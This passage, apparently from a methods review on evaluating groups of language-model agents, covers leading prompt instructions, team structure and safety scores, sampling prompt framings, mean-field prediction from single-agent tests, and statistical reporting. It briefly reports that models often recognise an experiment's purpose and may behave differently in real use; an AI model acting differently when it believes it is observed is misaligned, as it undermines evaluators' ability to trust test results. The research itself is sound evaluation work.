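- In a study of herd behaviour, agents read how many others had chosen each answer. When they took part in a discussion instead, they switched answers less often. The odds of switching were about 1.5 times as high in the original design.
- In a study of how networks grow, a few agents collected a large share of the friendships. This also happened in the redesigned version.

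The paper's abstract overstates these results when it describes the effects as often vanishing or reversing. Two effects shrank by just over two-fifths, and the last one persisted. The retests are still convincing evidence that a single sentence can produce much of a reported group effect.

Any edit to a prompt might change the results, so the researchers needed to check in the fake-news retest that removing the confirmation-bias line did more than an ordinary rewording would. As a control, they reworded both versions of the prompt. The gap between the versions shrank from 23 points to 16 (95% interval 8 to 24) but did not disappear.

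### Leading instructions in real deployments

Instructing agents to show confirmation bias ruins a study meant to discover whether people-like agents develop it. Such an instruction is much less of a problem when the aim is to predict how a group of AI agents will behave, because deployed agents routinely get leading instructions, such as to protect the customer's interests, keep costs down, or distrust messages from outside the company. If all fifty of a company's agents have such a line in their prompts, θ for that company should be measured with the line in place, since that is the system the company runs.

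*The PIMMUR Principles* accepts this limit. Its conditions do not apply to studies that ask whether a given collection of machines shows some behaviour. A group of identical copies, for example, fails the profile condition as a model of a human crowd, but identical copies are often what a company deploys. (The related worry, that copies agree only because they share a bias, is one that Yang's check for model priors addresses.)

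Two parts of the critique still matter for AI groups. First, a result obtained with a leading instruction reflects both the model and the instruction, so an evaluator who wants to attribute it to the model needs runs without the instruction. Second, agents that recognise an experiment may behave differently in real use, even with the same prompt. Six recent models correctly identified the purpose in 65% of cases when shown the instructions from the 576 studies. The naming game may have the same problem, since most of the models that Barrie and Törnberg questioned recognised it as a coordination game.

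### How a team divides its work

How the agents are organised is part of the protocol, and changing it can affect the result as much as changing a prompt. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, the team of nine had eight programmers that could not message one another and a manager that split the work among them. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the agents two goals that could not both be met, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. A lower score therefore means that the team chose a different compromise between the goals rather than lacked the skill to do better.

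They also had single agents and teams build a program to recommend news articles, again with conflicting goals: little misinformation and many views. With about 30 runs for each model and set-up, the ranking of the models changed completely:

| Model | Team's safety score compared with a single agent's: sepsis | Team's safety score compared with a single agent's: news |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
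| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

The model with the largest gap on one task had the smallest gap on the other, so a small gap on one task is poor evidence that a model's gap will be small on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues also reorganised the teams. A group chat helped some models, but having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program, worked better. Averaged over the five models in the sepsis task, a single agent's program caught 24 points more cases than the ordinary team's. Adding a safety lead to the team gained 26 points, adding a written safety specification from the manager gained 15, and adding both gained 32. The lead's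 effect varied across models and the specification's was inconsistent, so using both is the safest choice. Even with both, Opus 4.6 teams were still 8 points short in the news task.

These additions also tell agents to care about safety, which might have been enough by itself to change the results. To check this, Srinivasan and colleagues ran single agents with two extra sentences about responsibility for safety, and used the range between the two kinds of single agent as their target. This is a good control for any comparison in which reorganising the team also changes the wording.

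Their explanation is that nobody in the ordinary team feels responsible for the whole. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice the missed cases or try to fix them. Accounting for these three behaviours reduces the advantage of single agents in the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. It hardly changes the effect of the document, so the document probably works by making agents more cautious in their own parts. However, this analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between team structures, because runs were not randomly assigned to include testing or fixing. In the news task, the same behaviours explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

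### One agent per user

Unlike the agents in those teams, which shared a task, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) served different people. The study compared one coordinator serving all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios and usually ran each set-up 20 times per scenario. The scenarios covered four situations: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients sharing a clinic's full calendar, and friends sharing a food order or a booking.

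The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in teams whose agents could message one another. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The clinic rows show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Situation | Opus 5: coordinator / team | Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
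| Code queue | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 83% / 71% | 89% / 85% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85% / 70% | 60% / 45% |

In the fourth situation, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

The comparison between a coordinator and a team measures the effect of the whole arrangement, because several things change at once. A coordinator sees every request and can act on all of them, while an agent in a team has to learn what the others need and may lack the authority to settle a conflict. Whether team members could message each other also mattered. Without messages, teams sharing a computing budget reached only 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81%, against 70% with them), perhaps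 because they could still share information through patient notes and the calendar.

Team size affected the share of agents that took part. In teams of four sharing the computing budget, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop.

Paliskara and colleagues could often fix the teams, but each fix suited a particular situation. In the computing-budget situation, adding a lead agent helped at every team size. In the clinic, adding three instructions, such as not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%. The coordinator's rate was 84%, but in runs without those instructions.

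For the food orders and bookings, they reran cases in which a team had failed. With nothing changed, 46% of the Opus 5 reruns honoured the special request, so some of the original failures were due to chance. Allowing only a lead to check out made almost no difference (47%), but blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%.

### Sampling framings as well as seeds

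An experimenter who wants a result that holds for more than one wording can draw several framings and include the variation between them in the error. With F framings and K runs of each, the variance of the average outcome has the same form as for runs on several networks:

s²(between framings)/F + s²(between runs of the same framing)/(F × K)

As an illustration, suppose that the true rate of some group outcome varies between framings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Individual runs vary around the rate for their framing with a standard deviation of 45 points, which is about right for a yes/no outcome that happens 65% of the time. With 200 runs, the experimenter can choose among these designs:

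| Framings | Runs of each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 50 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 1 | 3.4 |

With four framings, the squared error is 15²/4 + 45²/200 = 56.3 + 10.1 = 66.4, so the error is 8.1 points. Increasing the runs to 2,000 with the same four framings would only reduce it to 7.6, so adding sixteen framings helps far more than adding 1,800 runs. An experimenter who used one framing and ignored the variation between framings would report an error of 3.2 points when the real error is 15.3.

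One run per framing gives the smallest error, but then the experimenter cannot separate the effect of wording from chance. Framings also take work to write and check. If preparing one costs as much as c runs, the most efficient number of runs per framing is

K = √c × s(between runs)/s(between framings)

In the example, the ratio of the two standard deviations is 3. The best K is about 10 if a framing uses as much of the budget as 11 runs, and 3 if it uses as much as one run.

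Running each framing several times also lets researchers estimate how much wording matters. With ten runs of each of the 20 framings, the framing averages would have a standard deviation of about 20.7 points. This is larger than the true 15 because chance differences between runs add 45²/10 = 202.5 to the variance. Subtracting that from 20.7² leaves about 225, which is 15². Four framings are too few for this estimate, because a standard deviation calculated from four values could easily be half the true one, even with unlimited runs of each framing.

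The formula assumes that the framings are a fair sample of some larger set, which the evaluator should describe. Twenty paraphrases by one person or one language model are probably more alike than prompts from twenty companies, so using them would make wording look less important than it is. It is better to ask several people to write a prompt from the same list of facts, and better still to use real prompts if the evaluator can get them.

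As with seeds, an experimenter comparing two conditions should use the same framings in both, so that any effect the conditions share cancels out. The difference between the conditions can still depend heavily on the framing. Ezaki and colleagues tested whether Luna agents would spread out more if they knew that nine agents were competing. With the compact report, knowing this raised the share choosing the larger server from 71% to 92%. With the expanded report, it lowered the share from 100% to 80%. The average effect was zero, with an interval of about 5 percentage points either way. That interval applies to repeated runs with these two layouts, and a third layout could easily give an effect outside it.

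### Which changes to average over

Averaging makes sense only across versions of the same situation. Paraphrasing, reordering the options, or giving them different arbitrary names does not change the facts, the rewards, the possible actions or each agent's responsibilities. If these changes affect the outcome, the variation is a kind of error, and the experimenter can average over it and report its size.

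Changing the incentives, roles or information that agents receive creates a different setting, with its own θ. Examples are adding a safety lead and removing an instruction to show confirmation bias. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) tested an epidemic simulation and found that behaviour departed from the original when a new prompt changed the agent's situation. It also warns that testing prompts can become prohibitively expensive, which is a reason to decide beforehand which changes to sample and which to study separately.

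It can be hard to tell whether a change affects only the wording or also the information. The two status reports contained the same capacity figures, but an empty list of confirmations suggests that confirmations can be sent and that none has arrived, and a reader could reasonably act on that. Experimenters can check by showing both versions to a few people who don't know the hypothesis and asking whether anything in them would justify a different choice. If these people disagree, the experimenters can report each version separately.

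It is also better to report results separately when versions that should be equivalent give very different rates. If the outcome occurs in 5% of runs under half of the paraphrases and in 95% under the rest, the average of 50% doesn't describe any actual deployment. For a harmful outcome, the rate under the worst ordinary paraphrase matters more than the average. As with the worst mixture, that rate needs to be measured again in a fresh set of runs.

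A company that tests only its own fixed prompts should still include a few paraphrases of them, because someone will eventually edit the prompts. It should also repeat the test when the models' roles or the flow of information between them changes.

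## Predicting the group from tests of single agents

Running whole groups is expensive, especially when an experimenter has to vary the group size, the mix of agents and the prompt wording. It is cheaper to test a single agent in every social situation that could arise, record how often it makes each choice, and then compute what a group of such agents would do. Only the single-agent tests require running the language model.

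Tests of single agents can predict the group's behavior because an instance gets information about the group only through its prompt. If the prompt lists five past meetings, the instance's choice probabilities are the same whether those meetings happened or the experimenter made them up.

### From a table of responses to an equation

Flint and colleagues applied this method to the naming game by tabulating the model's choice probabilities for each of the 1,365 possible memories (two words, up to five meetings). To simulate a meeting, the program looks up the memories of two agents, draws a word for each, and updates both memories. One live run with 1,000 agents and 15 rounds would take about 30,000 calls to the model, 22 times the number of entries in the table. The same table works for any number of runs and any group size.

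For very large groups, an equation can replace the simulation. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. The mean-field prediction assumes that each agent meets partners drawn from the population as a whole, which gives

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The minus term removes the agents in state k that have a meeting, and the double sum adds the agents whose meeting puts them in state k. One unit of time is one meeting per agent.

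A *fixed point* is a set of shares that stays the same once the group reaches it. It is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows.

### A worked example

Suppose agents remember only their last meeting and choose between the words A and B. After a match, they repeat the word. After a mismatch, an agent that said B switches to A with probability 0.95, and an agent that said A switches to B with probability 0.90. Agents that have not yet had a meeting choose by coin flip.

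Let u be the share of choices that are A. A meeting leaves an agent remembering two As with probability u², and remembering each of the two kinds of mismatch with probability u(1 − u). The agent then says A with probability 1 after two As, 0.95 or 0.10 after a mismatch, and 0 after two Bs. The rate of change is therefore

du/dt = u² + (0.95 + 0.10) × u(1 − u) − u = 0.05 × u(1 − u)

The fixed points are u = 1, where everyone says A, and u = 0, where everyone says B. The rate is positive everywhere between them, so agreement on A is stable and agreement on B is unstable. A very large group that starts evenly split reaches 99% A after about 92 meetings per agent. If the agents treated the words alike, the two mismatch probabilities would add up to 1 and there would be no drift.

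Measuring such a small asymmetry takes many samples. With 200 sampled answers for each kind of mismatch, the 95% interval for the drift of 0.05 would run from about −0.001 to 0.101, so the experimenter could not quite rule out that B wins. Reading the probabilities directly from the model's scores avoids this sampling error.

### When agreement on either word can last

In the worked example, only one kind of agreement is stable. With five remembered meetings, both can be. The test is the largest eigenvalue at the fixed point, which is the growth rate of the fastest-growing small disturbance (or, if negative, the rate at which the slowest one dies out). The preprint by Flint and colleagues gives these values for "White" and "African":

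| Model | Agreement on "White" | Agreement on "African" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.433 | −0.453 |
| GPT-4o | −0.616 | −0.918 |

If a very large Llama group has agreed on "White", a small disturbance doubles about every 1.6 meetings per agent, so the agreement breaks down. In a GPT-4o group, the disturbance dies out, so a large group that starts out using "White" would probably keep it.

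De Marzo and colleagues replaced the table with two numbers. In their experiments with lists of opinions, an agent's situation depends only on m, the first opinion's lead over the second. They added a bias to the earlier curve and fitted

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. β is again the majority force, and h is the model's bias towards the first opinion. The group settles where m = tanh(β(m + h)). If β is above 1, a large group can stay on the opinion its members disfavour as long as the size of h is below

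h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

For β = 2, this limit is 0.27. If h is 0.2, an agent that sees an even split picks the favoured opinion 69% of the time, but a large group that starts with the disfavoured opinion can keep it, with about 94% of its agents holding it. If h is 0.3, the group switches to the favoured opinion.

To check the formula, De Marzo and colleagues ran ten groups on each of 20 opinion pairs per model, starting with 95% of agents holding the disfavoured opinion. The formula correctly separated the pairs on which groups kept that opinion from those on which they returned to the favoured one. Of all pairs, more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B and about 30% for GPT-5 mini fell in the range where agreement on the disfavoured opinion can last.

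### When agents keep the same partners

This kind of mean-field calculation assumes that any agent can meet any other. Passaro and colleagues took the tables from the naming game and placed the simulated agents on networks with fixed contacts. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. The two exceptions were GPT-4o pairs, one of which was "she" and "he". "She" won in 95% of groups of 1,000 and in all larger groups when any two agents could meet, but "he" won in 71% of groups of 1,000 and in all groups of 100,000 when each agent had four fixed contacts.

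Fixed contacts also helped Llama groups agree on "old" or "young". Groups of 1,000 or more never agreed when any agent could meet any other, but always agreed when each had four fixed contacts. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the contacts before every meeting, the groups again failed to agree. Agents that keep meeting one another develop related memories, which the equation leaves out. A simulation based on the same table can include this effect, but only if the experimenter knows the network.

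### Counting contacts as well as shares

Prompts on a social network may include the agent's number of contacts, which prompts in the naming game never do. When they include it, tests of single agents should too. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied networks of 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The agents decided whether to reshare one of four political posts, two about migration, one about defunding the police and one about gun rights. The prompt contained the post and said that m of the k accounts the agent follows supported it. A few agents shared the post at the start. Each of the others decided when a contact shared it, and an agent that declined decided again whenever another contact shared it.

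Baumann and Starnini first questioned single agents, 200 times for each post and each combination of how many contacts an agent had and how many of them had shared the post. When 20% of its contacts had shared, an agent with 10 contacts shared with probability 0.01 at most, while an agent with 100 contacts shared with probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once 28% to 34% of those contacts had shared. For agents with 152 contacts, 8% to 12% was enough.

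Because an agent decides again at each increase, these probabilities have to be combined. If f(m, k) is the probability of sharing at a single decision, the probability that an agent has shared by the time m contacts have is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, if an agent shares with probability 0.2 when one contact has shared and 0.5 when two have, the probability that it has shared by the second contact is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

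They put F into a mean-field theory for networks and compared its predictions with full runs on three kinds of network: random networks with an average of two or five contacts per agent, and a network with a few highly connected hubs. The predictions came close to the full runs, including on the tipping point, which is the share of agents that must share a post at the start for it to reach at least half the agents.

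Predictions were much less accurate when they ignored the number of contacts. Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured curves over all numbers of contacts, so that only the fraction mattered. On the network with hubs, this version predicted that at most 1% of agents had to share at the start for the post to take off, while the full measurement gave 4% to 13%. The average overestimated how easily the post would spread because it counted each number of contacts equally, which gave agents with ten or more contacts 94% of the weight although they made up only 11% of the network. Weighting each number of contacts by how many agents had it reduced the average error in the final share of agents reached, across all posts and networks, from 14 percentage points to 9.

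The averaged curve could also predict too little sharing. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the gun post, the agent shared it 82% of the time, but the averaged curve gave 45%. On the sparsest network, the averaged curve therefore failed to predict a cascade that reached most of the agents. Using a measurement from one large group was no better. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. When they matched the fraction of contacts who had shared, every post swept through every network from the smallest starting group. When they matched the number instead, posts hardly spread at all.

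The agents saw only the post, m and k, so the success of the full measurement shows only that the mean-field theory works when the measurement includes everything the agents respond to. Even so, the post about the police spread slightly earlier than predicted. On the two random networks, the full runs with this post were closer to the averaged prediction than to the one that should have been more accurate. Errors in the measured probabilities, which have standard errors of up to 3.5 points, may partly explain this.

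The method also does not always take fewer queries than full runs. The measurement took about two million queries per post. A full run on the network with five contacts on average takes at most about 5,000, so two million queries would be enough for 400 full runs. Hubs account for most of the queries. On the two random networks, no agent had more than 18 contacts, which leaves 171 combinations and 34,200 queries, about as many as seven full runs.

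### Influence from one neighbour and from a group

An experimenter can also measure the wrong situation. Yang, whose check for model priors appeared earlier, measured how far an agent's opinion moves when a neighbour's stated opinion changes. A value of 0 means that the agent ignores the neighbour, and 1 means that it adopts the neighbour's opinion completely. In this test, the neighbour's opinion was a number from 0 to 100. Yang also measured how strongly a group that argued in ordinary text pulled a single agent towards its position. Finally, Yang ran groups of six agents that discussed an issue in text:

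| Model | Influence of one neighbour (number) | Influence of a group (text) | Final spread of opinions in real groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The one-neighbour test predicted that DeepSeek groups would agree most easily and Claude groups least, but the real groups did the reverse. The test with a matching group correctly separated the two models whose groups agreed from the three whose groups did not, and it still did so when Yang changed the network, the group size or the starting opinions.

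Yang then added eleven open models. Across all sixteen, the correlation between the influence of a matching group and the final spread was −0.70 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.48). It is negative because stronger influence leaves less disagreement. This correlation accounts for about half of the variation between models. Mixtral-8x22B was one exception. It responded strongly to the group in the test, but groups made up of Mixtral-8x22B agents stayed divided.

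The two tests differed in medium as well as in the number of neighbours, since the one-neighbour test used numbers and the other used text. When a single neighbour wrote an argument instead of giving a number, the influence on GPT-5.5 rose to 0.35 and the influence on DeepSeek fell to 0.27, which was enough to reverse their order. The one-neighbour test may have failed as much because of the medium as because of the missing neighbours, so a useful test of a single agent has to copy both.

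### The same group result from different rules

Individual responses can be enough to predict how a group will behave, but group behaviour is much weaker evidence of how individuals respond. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had language models repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a network. They tried nine open models and chose a version of Llama 4 because its groups came closest to the human average.

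On a grid of 625 players, cooperation in the Llama groups fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. Average cooperation was roughly similar, at 29% for Llama and 37% for people. But cooperation rates varied less between individual Llama agents, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for people. The decision rules differed even more. After an agent had cooperated, its probability of cooperating again, given what its neighbours had just done, differed from the human figure by an average of 39 percentage points. After an agent had defected, its response to cooperating neighbours was in the opposite direction to people's.

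Even players that act at random can resemble humans on some of these measures. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues simulated players that each cooperated at random, with a probability equal to the average human cooperation rate. On a second network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, the distribution of individual cooperation rates among these random players was closer to the human distribution than that of the Llama agents.

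An evaluator who adjusts a rule for individual agents until it reproduces the group totals may still have the wrong rule, because different rules can produce the same totals in one setting and different totals in another. The mistake could stay hidden until someone changes the rewards or the network.

### Was the tendency in the individuals all along?

If tests of single agents can predict the group, a sceptic may say that the tendency was in the individuals all along and that "collective propensity" is just a name for something we failed to measure. The argument needs three premises:

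1. An agent's choice probabilities depend only on the model and the prompt.
2. An experimenter can measure these probabilities by testing one agent at a time.
3. The group outcome follows from these probabilities and the protocol.

All three hold for the two-word naming game. Flint and colleagues simulated agents that contain only entries from a table, and groups of these agents still develop preferences. Explaining those preferences doesn't require an additional group-level force.

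But the conclusion goes further than the premises, because the protocol in the third premise isn't a property of any agent. GPT-4o's table for "she" and "he" is the same whether the agents mix freely or keep four fixed contacts, yet large groups settle on "she" under one arrangement and "he" under the other. If the tendency were in the individuals, each agent would have to tend towards both words. A better account is that each agent has a set of responses, and the arrangement of the group determines which word those responses lead the group to settle on.

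The objection also relies on two meanings of "individual tendency". The term can mean what an agent does alone, with no memories and no messages, or how it would respond to any situation, including those that only a group creates. In the worked example above, the habit of giving up B more readily than A is individual only in the second sense, so a test of the agent alone would miss it.

It is good to test single agents in more situations where possible, as Baumann and Starnini did. But evaluators still have to calculate which situations the group will produce and how often. Such tests can therefore justify replacing some group runs with simulations, but they don't justify the usual practice of testing a model with one user and assuming that a thousand copies will behave in the same way.

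### When full group runs are still necessary

The table of responses quickly becomes too large as the memory or the number of words grows. With two words and ten remembered meetings instead of five, there are 1,398,101 possible memories. With ten words and five meetings, there are about ten billion. An experimenter can test a sample of these memories, but has to know which ones will be common, and the most direct way to find out is to run the group.

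When agents write free text, nobody can list all the situations they might face. *Physics of Agents* mostly studied groups of 32 agents that exchanged short messages for eight rounds. For three of the four small models tested, predictions based on each agent's persona and the question, ignoring the messages, were close to chance. A formula that included the influence of neighbours predicted the next opinion with a balanced accuracy of 75% to 86%, where chance is 50%. But the researchers had fitted that formula to changes of opinion in real groups, so they still had to run groups. Accuracy fell to between 61% and 77% when they predicted all eight rounds from the starting opinions. Repeated runs with the same personas, network and question often ended differently, which limits how well any method could predict a single run.

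Tools add a further problem because they let agents affect one another without exchanging messages. An agent that edits a shared file or takes the last place in a queue changes what the next agent finds. A table would need an entry for every state of the files and queues as well as for every memory, so full runs in a copy of the real environment are usually simpler.

Agents may also change during or between runs, which puts a table measured at the start out of date. Users may replace their agents with more successful ones, agents may learn from experience, or a hosted model's behaviour may change while its name stays the same, as GPT-6 Luna's did in the server task.

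Combining the two methods is often best. Baumann and Starnini suggest starting with one measured response for all agents, then measuring a separate one for each persona, and then letting the response depend on the agent's history. At each stage, the experimenter compares the prediction with full runs and stops when they agree. The full runs should include settings near the predicted tipping point, where small errors in the measured response have the largest effect. Far below that point, even a poor measurement may be enough to predict correctly that a post will not spread.

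## How to report the uncertainty

Suppose a study concludes that agents "settle on M 70% of the time". This could mean 7 runs out of 10 or 700 out of 1,000, with groups of three agents or of 10,000. To interpret the figure or repeat the experiment, a reader also needs to know:

- the outcome, defined precisely enough that someone else could score a run
- the number of agents, and the mix of models, instructions and roles
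- the framings, with full prompts, and the number of runs of each
- the number of independent runs
- the rule for ending a run, and the rule for deciding how many runs to do
- the number of runs that crashed, and of those that reached the time limit without a result
- the exact model identifiers, dates and settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort

The rule for deciding how many runs to do matters because testing for significance after every ten runs and stopping at the first significant result gives many chances of a false alarm. For a normally distributed measurement, ten such tests raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 19%.

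Refusals and crashed runs can also change the result. In the server task of Ezaki and colleagues, 111 of 216 Claude Opus 5.5 agents with a private number chose the larger server, 33 chose the smaller one, and 72 refused to answer. The larger server's share was therefore 51% of all agents but 77% of those that answered. When runs crash, the experimenter can report the lowest and highest shares possible if every run had finished. For example, if 28 of 36 finished runs ended on M and four others crashed, the share for all 40 would have been between 70% and 80%.

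Official guidance covers only part of this list. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comment. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and claims that stay within what the benchmark was meant to cover. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, a network whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, recommends defining precisely what a test measures and documenting every change to the protocol. But the NAAIMES document excludes tests of propensities, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, so an evaluator of agent groups has to adapt advice written for other purposes.

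### Intervals for a share of runs

If the tendency appears in 28 of 40 runs, the usual 95% interval, calculated with the same formula as for single instances, is 56% to 84%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends error bars of this kind for tests of language models. They work well with thousands of observations, but experiments on groups often have a few dozen runs.

The formula fails near 0 and 1 because it estimates the chance error from the observed share. If the outcome occurs in none of 40 runs, the estimated error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. If it occurs in one, two or three runs, the lower limit is negative. An outcome with a true rate of 2% has a 45% chance of not occurring in any of 40 runs, in which case the experimenter would report with apparent certainty that it never happens.

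Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value. They simulated 80,000 test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 yes/no answers each. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 answers, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed data, was also unreliable.

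The *Wilson interval* avoids the problem by asking which true rates p are compatible with the data, using the chance error that each p would imply. If p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of runs, the interval contains every p for which

(p̂ − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n

Solving for p gives the two limits:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 28 of 40, the numerator is 0.748 ± 0.150 and the denominator is 1.096, so the interval runs from 55% to 82%. The differences are larger near the ends of the scale:

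| Runs with the outcome | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 of 40 | 50% to 80% | 50% to 78% |
| 28 of 40 | 56% to 84% | 55% to 82% |
| 38 of 40 | 88% to 102% | 84% to 99% |
| 40 of 40 | 100% to 100% | 91% to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found the Wilson interval to be among the best for yes/no data. The paper scored each method by the width of its intervals, plus a penalty when an interval missed the true value. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the true value and the nearest end of the interval.

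### Outcomes that never occurred

When a harmful outcome occurs in none of n runs, the reader mainly needs an upper limit on its rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no such outcome is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an outcome occurs in 0 of 40 runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is 7.2%. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 runs without the outcome, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995. If the outcome never occurs in n runs, the limit is roughly 3/n.

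The same calculation helps when every run gives the same result. In several conditions, all 24 groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 completed six jobs, so the bootstrap interval for the average was 6.00 to 6.00. Ezaki and colleagues warn that such an interval describes that sample and does not make future results certain. With 24 groups, up to about 12% of future groups could still give a different result.

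Intervals are especially important when someone has set a limit on the acceptable rate. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) point out in *HiBayES* that a single number is not enough to judge by when it falls close to the limit. Suppose a company will accept a group failure rate of up to 10%, and its test finds 3 failures in 40 runs. The observed rate of 7.5% is below the limit, but the Wilson interval runs from 3% to 20%. If all rates were equally plausible before the test, there is now a 40% probability that the true rate is above 10%.

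### When the average describes no run

A precise average can still mislead. Here are three invented populations, each with 40 runs in which an average of 50% of agents choose A:

| Share of agents choosing A | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 0 runs | 2 | 36 | 2 | 0 |
| Population 2 | 20 runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Population 3 | 8 runs | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

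If A is a service with room for 60% of the agents, it overloads in 5% of runs with the first population, 50% with the second and 40% with the third. If each run with the second population ends with all or none of the agents on A, the 95% interval for the average share on A is about 34% to 66%, and no run ends within that range. The interval shows how precisely the experiment estimates the average, but a company that will operate one population needs to know how a single run may end.

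In the GPT-6.1 Sol groups that shared a number, an average of 6.7 of nine agents chose the larger server, but no group had between three and eight agents there.

Averages over tasks can hide a similar split. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the coding agent DeepSWE-preview on 500 tasks, and in one software framework it solved an average of 34.4% of them per attempt. If every task had this chance of success, then over five attempts the agent would solve about 0.5% of tasks every time and 88% at least once. The actual figures were 15.5% and 52.9%, so some tasks were much easier for the agent than others.

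An experimenter should show the results of individual runs, either as a histogram or as one dot per run. When populations settle on one of two options, A or B, it is enough to report how many runs settled on A, on B, and on neither.

For results over several group sizes, a good plot shows a point and a 95% Wilson interval at each tested size, with unresolved runs as a separate curve. The same kind of plot works when the variable is the share of one kind of agent in a two-part mix. With three kinds, a grid with a count such as "9/40" in each cell is easier to read. Each interval applies only to its own point, since an outcome can reverse at a size between two tested ones. The chance that all the intervals contain their true values is also lower than 95%. With ten sizes tested separately, it is about 60%, and 99.5% intervals would raise it to about 95%.

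### Multilevel models

An experiment with several models and framings produces runs that fall into overlapping groups. A *multilevel model* estimates the variation at each level at once. For an agent's probability p of choosing A, a simple version is

log(p/(1 − p)) = overall level + model effect + framing effect + run effect

The left side is the log odds, which can take any value, so the effects can add up without pushing p below 0 or above 1. The analysis assumes that the effects at each level come from a bell curve centered on zero, and estimates the width of each curve from the data. Because the same wording often affects models differently, an effect for each combination of model and framing is usually worth adding.

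This version suits populations in which agents remain divided. If every run ends in unanimous agreement, the run effects would have to be enormous, and a bell curve would describe them badly. In that case, analysing one yes-or-no outcome per run, without a run effect, is better.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, applied statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary of this work, *New Report*, gives an example of what an average leaves out. The language models scored about 83% on each of two tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the fallacy task, scores differed less from question to question, but repeated answers to the same question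 varied more.

Keller and colleagues also distinguish performance on a benchmark's questions from performance on the wider set of similar questions. The same distinction applies to framings. In the earlier illustration with 20 framings and ten runs of each, the standard error is about 3.2 points for those 20 framings but 4.6 for all similar ones. A report should state whether its interval is for the framings tested or for all similar ones.

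Multilevel models also improve the estimates for individual framings through *partial pooling*, which pulls each one towards the overall average. On the percentage scale, the calculation is approximately

estimate = w × (framing's own average) + (1 − w) × (overall average)

w = s²(between framings) / [s²(between framings) + s²(between runs)/K]

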